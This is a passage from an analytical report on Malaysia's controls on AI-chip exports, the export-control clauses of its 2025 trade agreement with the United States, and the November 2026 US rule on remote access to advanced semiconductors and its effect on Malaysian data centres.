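A list of importers might not have helped with the two airport shipments either. Those servers were in transit under false descriptions, and their owners may never have appeared in any records as Malaysian customers. Finding such cargo depends on inspections and tip-offs. The press reports do not explain why customs inspected these shipments.

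Malaysia has meanwhile told data centre operators across 117 approved projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted firms, The News International reported. This comes close to enforcing another country's unilateral export controls, although MITI had repeated in November that Malaysia does not do this. The order may stop Speedmatrix from operating in Malaysia, but it will not establish where the company's chips went. Evicting a tenant could even make its chips harder to trace, because the servers would have to move.

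### False declarations, charges and permits

MITI noted in its 13 November statement that giving customs false information about AI chips is a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967. This offence is separate from failing to give notice under section 12. It concerns what the shipper told customs about the goods, so prosecutors could avoid arguing over whether the shipper suspected a weapons use.

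Making a false declaration could be the easier charge in the airport cases, where customs says the papers described whole servers as components. Singapore's prosecutors took a similar approach in the 2025 server case, charging fraud. But an exporter who describes the servers truthfully and ships them without notifying MITI has not made a false declaration, so the authorities would have to use the Strategic Trade Act. Customs said in June that it was investigating under section 12, and neither seizure announcement, as reported, mentioned a charge under the Customs Act.

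Public statements and press reports on these cases up to 1 December 2026 mention no charge or conviction in Malaysia. The furthest reported step is the detention of one suspect in June. A charge may have gone unreported, and cross-border investigations take time. By mid-November, the United States, which has enforced its chip controls for longer, had charged seventeen people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

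No prosecution over the chips has been reported, so there is also no reported ruling on the weapons-use condition in section 12. The airport cases could be the first test of that condition if prosecutors use the section, but they would need it less if they can prove a false declaration.

In its published statements on the rule, MITI has not said how many notices it has received, or how many permits it has granted or refused. The number of notices would be especially useful. If very few exporters had filed one, that could mean either that hardly anyone was exporting the chips or that exporters were ignoring the rule, and MITI could use customs data to check which.

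## What has Malaysia promised the United States on export controls?

In the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART), a trade deal with the United States, Malaysia promised to bring its rules into line with American export controls. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Donald Trump signed the deal in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, three months after the permit rule took effect. Malaysia had not ratified it by mid-2026, so the promise was not yet legally binding. In November 2026 the United States imposed its own restrictions on chips going to Malaysia.

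### What the two security articles require

The export-control terms are in Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). The agreement's articles do not mention AI chips or the July 2025 rule. Nearly every clause says that Malaysia "shall" do something, but what it must do ranges from copying American measures to merely exploring an idea:

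| Clause | What Malaysia would have to do | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1(1) | Match a US import restriction on a third country, or agree on a timeline for doing so | "shall adopt or maintain" |
| 5.1(2) | Act against unfair practices by foreign-controlled companies in Malaysia, such as exporting to the US below market price | "shall adopt and implement", in line with Malaysian law |
| 5.1(3) | Copy the effect of US measures that favour shipbuilding and shipping by market economies | "shall adopt", through its domestic regulatory process |
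| 5.2(1) | Align with US export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them | "shall" cooperate, align and ensure, through its domestic regulatory process |
| 5.2(2) | Work with the US towards restricting dealings with people and companies on US lists | "shall cooperate", in line with Malaysian law |
| 5.2(3) | Look into screening foreign investment for security risks | "shall explore" |

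Article 5.1 is mostly about imports. It would not oblige Malaysia to copy an American ban on selling chips to China, because that is not an import restriction. But if Washington put a duty on Chinese batteries, considered it a security matter and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to impose a restriction of equivalent effect or agree on a timetable with Washington. It could use the timetable to delay, but the clause gives it no explicit right to refuse. Its best argument for refusing would be that the clause is meant to address a "shared" concern and Malaysia does not share this one. The agreement doesn't specify who decides whether a concern is shared.

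Article 5.2(1) probably would. It gives Malaysia three duties. Malaysia must cooperate with the United States through the existing multilateral regimes, which are groups of governments that agree on which goods to control. It must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". And it must ensure that its companies do not "backfill" or undermine those controls. Backfilling means selling a customer a substitute for something American companies may not supply. The third duty would plainly cover a Malaysian trader who resold Nvidia servers to a banned Chinese buyer. It might also cover a Malaysian manufacturer that sold the same buyer its own product.

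The words "in force" could refer to the controls that existed when the two governments signed, or to whatever controls the United States has at any given time. On the second reading, Malaysia would have agreed in advance to follow rules not yet written. The present tense and the word "all" make the second reading more natural, but a Malaysian government that wanted to resist later controls could argue for the first.

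The duty concerning blacklisted people and companies is softer, requiring some effort but not a ban. Under Article 5.2(2), Malaysia must cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' transactions with anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List or either of two sanctions lists kept by the US Treasury.

In return, Article 5.2(4) offers Malaysia very little on chips. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating on security, it "may" take this into account when administering its export controls, but it doesn't have to loosen them.

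Article 2.1 could also affect how Malaysia tracks chips, because it bars Malaysia from using import licensing in a way that restricts American goods. If MITI introduced import licences for AI chips, an automatic licence that only recorded each importer would probably be allowed, but one that MITI could refuse would be harder to defend. The article applies only to goods that originate in the United States, and it's unclear whether an American-designed chip made in Taiwan would count.

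Under Article 7.4, a government that thinks the other has broken the agreement can review the agreement's terms and act under its own law, after consultations "when practicable". The articles provide for no court or arbitration panel, so the practical risk to Malaysia of breaking its promise would be US tariffs or tighter export controls. The United States can impose both without the agreement, which expressly preserves each side's right to raise tariffs for security reasons.

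### The dispute over sovereignty

Critics in Malaysia objected that the agreement ties the country to American policy and undermines its neutrality. MITI replied in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), updated on 3 November, eight days after the signing. MITI said that Article 5.1 does not require Malaysia to follow US sanctions, that the two governments must talk before any action, and that Malaysia need act only on shared concerns. Under Article 5.2, it said, the two countries would cooperate to control sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law, and it noted that Malaysia already had the Strategic Trade Act.

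MITI's account of Article 5.1 is partly right. The clause refers to a shared concern, and agreeing on a timeline takes some discussion. But once Malaysia receives a notification, the clause requires it to act or agree on when it will act. There is no separate step for the two sides to decide whether Malaysia should act.

The ministry's account of Article 5.2 is weaker because it describes only the duty to cooperate and omits the duties to align and to ensure that companies comply. The phrase "through its domestic regulatory process" lets Malaysia choose the legal instrument, but it is hard to read as also letting Malaysia choose whether to align, especially since the negotiators used much more cautious language for the blacklists in the next paragraph.

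MITI also argued that Malaysia's sovereignty was intact because it did not need to amend any law to sign the agreement. But governments can usually sign a treaty first and change their laws later, so the more important question is whether Malaysia would have to change its laws to comply. It might not have to for chip exports, because the minister could add chips to the Strategic Items List. However, American controls now also cover sales of chips between companies inside Malaysia and the renting of computing power to Chinese customers. The Strategic Trade Act covers neither, so full alignment would need new legislation.

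The critics' reading of the text is therefore more accurate, though MITI had a serious reason to sign. It put Malaysia's 2024 exports to the United States at RM198.65 billion and warned of tariffs of 24 per cent or more without a deal. It also argued that the United States was more likely to act unilaterally without the agreement.

In a statement on 13 November 2026, MITI repeated that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. This seems to contradict Malaysia's promise to align with all of America's, but Malaysia can do both if it writes its own rules to match the American ones and enforces those. The July 2025 Directive, which copies American thresholds, already works this way. MITI can truthfully say that its officers enforce only Malaysian law, but this approach protects Malaysia's legal independence more than its freedom to choose a different policy.

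### Ratification and the tariff ruling

The agreement enters into force 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another agreed date. Malaysia had still not ratified it in mid-2026, so Article 5.2 was a political commitment. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty should not act to defeat its purpose, which is a much lighter duty than carrying out each clause.

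The US Supreme Court weakened the bargain in February 2026, when it ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers law behind the "reciprocal" tariffs does not authorise tariffs. Malaysia had negotiated the agreement largely to limit those tariffs, which stood at 19 per cent for its goods. The ruling also removed the original legal basis for the threat in Article 5.3(3), which allows the United States to bring back the rate in Trump's original tariff order of April 2025 if Malaysia signs a trade deal that harms essential US interests.

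The ruling did not cancel the agreement, and the United States can still tax imports under other laws, including Section 232, a national-security provision. MITI had warned that Section 232 tariffs could hit semiconductors, and Malaysia exported RM56.2 billion worth of them to the United States in 2024. Tariff talks are continuing into 2027. Malaysia therefore has less to gain from ratifying quickly than it did in 2025, but openly refusing to align on chips could still hurt it in the talks.

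### The American restrictions of November 2026

The United States put a new rule into effect on 19 November 2026, without waiting for the agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the rule. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Two parts of the rule matter most for Malaysia.

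The first is a licence requirement based on destination. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion in those countries unacceptable. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian dealer needs a US licence to sell the chips to a Malaysian data centre. Chips going to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its data centre in Johor without the licence that a Malaysian-owned competitor would need.

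The second part covers data centres that serve third parties. Until this rule, American controls generally did not stop a foreign data centre from renting computing power to a Chinese company that could not have bought the chips. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which the bureau said that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. The bureau reaffirmed that view in 2014.

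Suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and the bureau will judge applications case by case. The test depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is based, so a Chinese company can't avoid the requirement by setting up a Malaysian subsidiary.

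The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives in March 2025 were using about 300 servers. If each server held eight H100s, a common configuration, their combined TPP was about 38 million, roughly three times the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because the bureau counts linked data centres together.

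The control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses chips it already has. An operator that bought servers for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer may need a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thought some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements could be contested.

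The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese retailer can therefore still use Malaysian servers to recommend shoes, but it would need to keep that work separate from training a general AI model.

The bureau also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. This gives Malaysia a reason to help enforce the American rule whether or not it ratifies the ART.

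### How Malaysia responded

Johari, MITI's minister, said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the new US rules on AI chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he said the rules would give investors "clear direction", although he was unsure how they would affect individual firms' financing. But the same day he said Malaysia was asking the US embassy and trade officials to explain the licensing requirements and the treatment of services to third parties, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the US government officially communicated the details.

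Johari's advice matched what MITI had been telling companies since March 2025. Data centre operators that want more Nvidia chips have to satisfy the US government anyway.

In late November MITI went further when it issued its notice, through the government's investment agency, telling data centres not to deal with Megaspeed and the six other blacklisted firms. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) described it beforehand as an advisory, which suggests guidance more than a legal ban. Even so, it was broader in one respect than the US Entity List, which restricts supplying the firms with goods, software and technology subject to US rules. MITI's notice also covered renting them floor space.

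Article 5.2(2) calls for this kind of cooperation, and Malaysia provided it although no ratification of the agreement had been reported. According to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), MITI said that the country "will not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls". These controls were mainly American, since Malaysia has none on renting out computing power.

### The effect on financing and operators

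Mustaffa reported that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2 per cent of the national total. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, said investors in Johor had become more selective but had not left. He expected projects to have trouble raising money if they relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the American rules.

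A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the future capacity that companies had signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He said operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity in advance to lock in the price, with half of the capacity reserved for Chinese clients. They considered the possible profit worth the risk of a penalty for unused power.

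His estimate comes from one anonymous source in the first days of the rule, so it is better evidence of the mood than of the eventual loss. But planned projects will plausibly suffer most. Johari put the maximum power demand of the 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts, while industry sources earlier in November put Malaysia's capacity at only 1,400 megawatts. Most of the capacity is therefore still to be built, and developers that aren't American will need licences for advanced chips they haven't yet received.

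The restrictions threaten other operators less. Industry sources told Mustaffa that exposure was uneven because Malaysian data centres also host social media and e-commerce services. Some of that work should qualify for the recommender exemption. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that data centres already faced questions over financing and returns, so the restrictions may not be the cause if a project fails in 2027.

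### Did Washington find the permit rule insufficient?

Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced permits to stop diversion, the United States called the risk of diversion there unacceptable. American officials would have had less need to license chip exports to Malaysia if they had trusted the permits to catch chips leaving the country. The exemption for American companies also suggests a lack of trust, because it relies on the buyer's nationality to prevent diversion and takes no account of Malaysian export checks.

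But the bureau's summary did not say that the permit rule had failed, or mention it at all. The bureau applied the same label to four other countries, and Bloomberg had reported a draft restriction on Malaysia and Thailand before the permit rule existed. Washington may have been returning to a plan it already wanted in July 2025. American politics also influenced the timing. Morrison Foerster linked the release of the US rule to worldwide attention to chip diversion and to expectations of tough questioning from Congress.

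Much of the American rule also addresses remote access, which Malaysia's permits could never control. The new restrictions on remote access show a gap in what the permit rule covers, but they aren't evidence of how well MITI ran it.

The destination licence is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction, because it deals with physical diversion, the problem the permits were meant to solve. It shows that Washington did not think Malaysia's controls were enough on their own, but not whether officials objected to the weapons-use condition, weak enforcement or the lack of any check on imports. The lack of import checks may have mattered most. In March 2025 the Americans had asked Malaysia to monitor every incoming Nvidia shipment, and the new licence lets them check most non-American buyers before the chips leave for Malaysia.

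The rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list of five, but the bureau's summary gives no conditions for removing one. Malaysia and its data-centre operators can submit objections until 19 January 2027.
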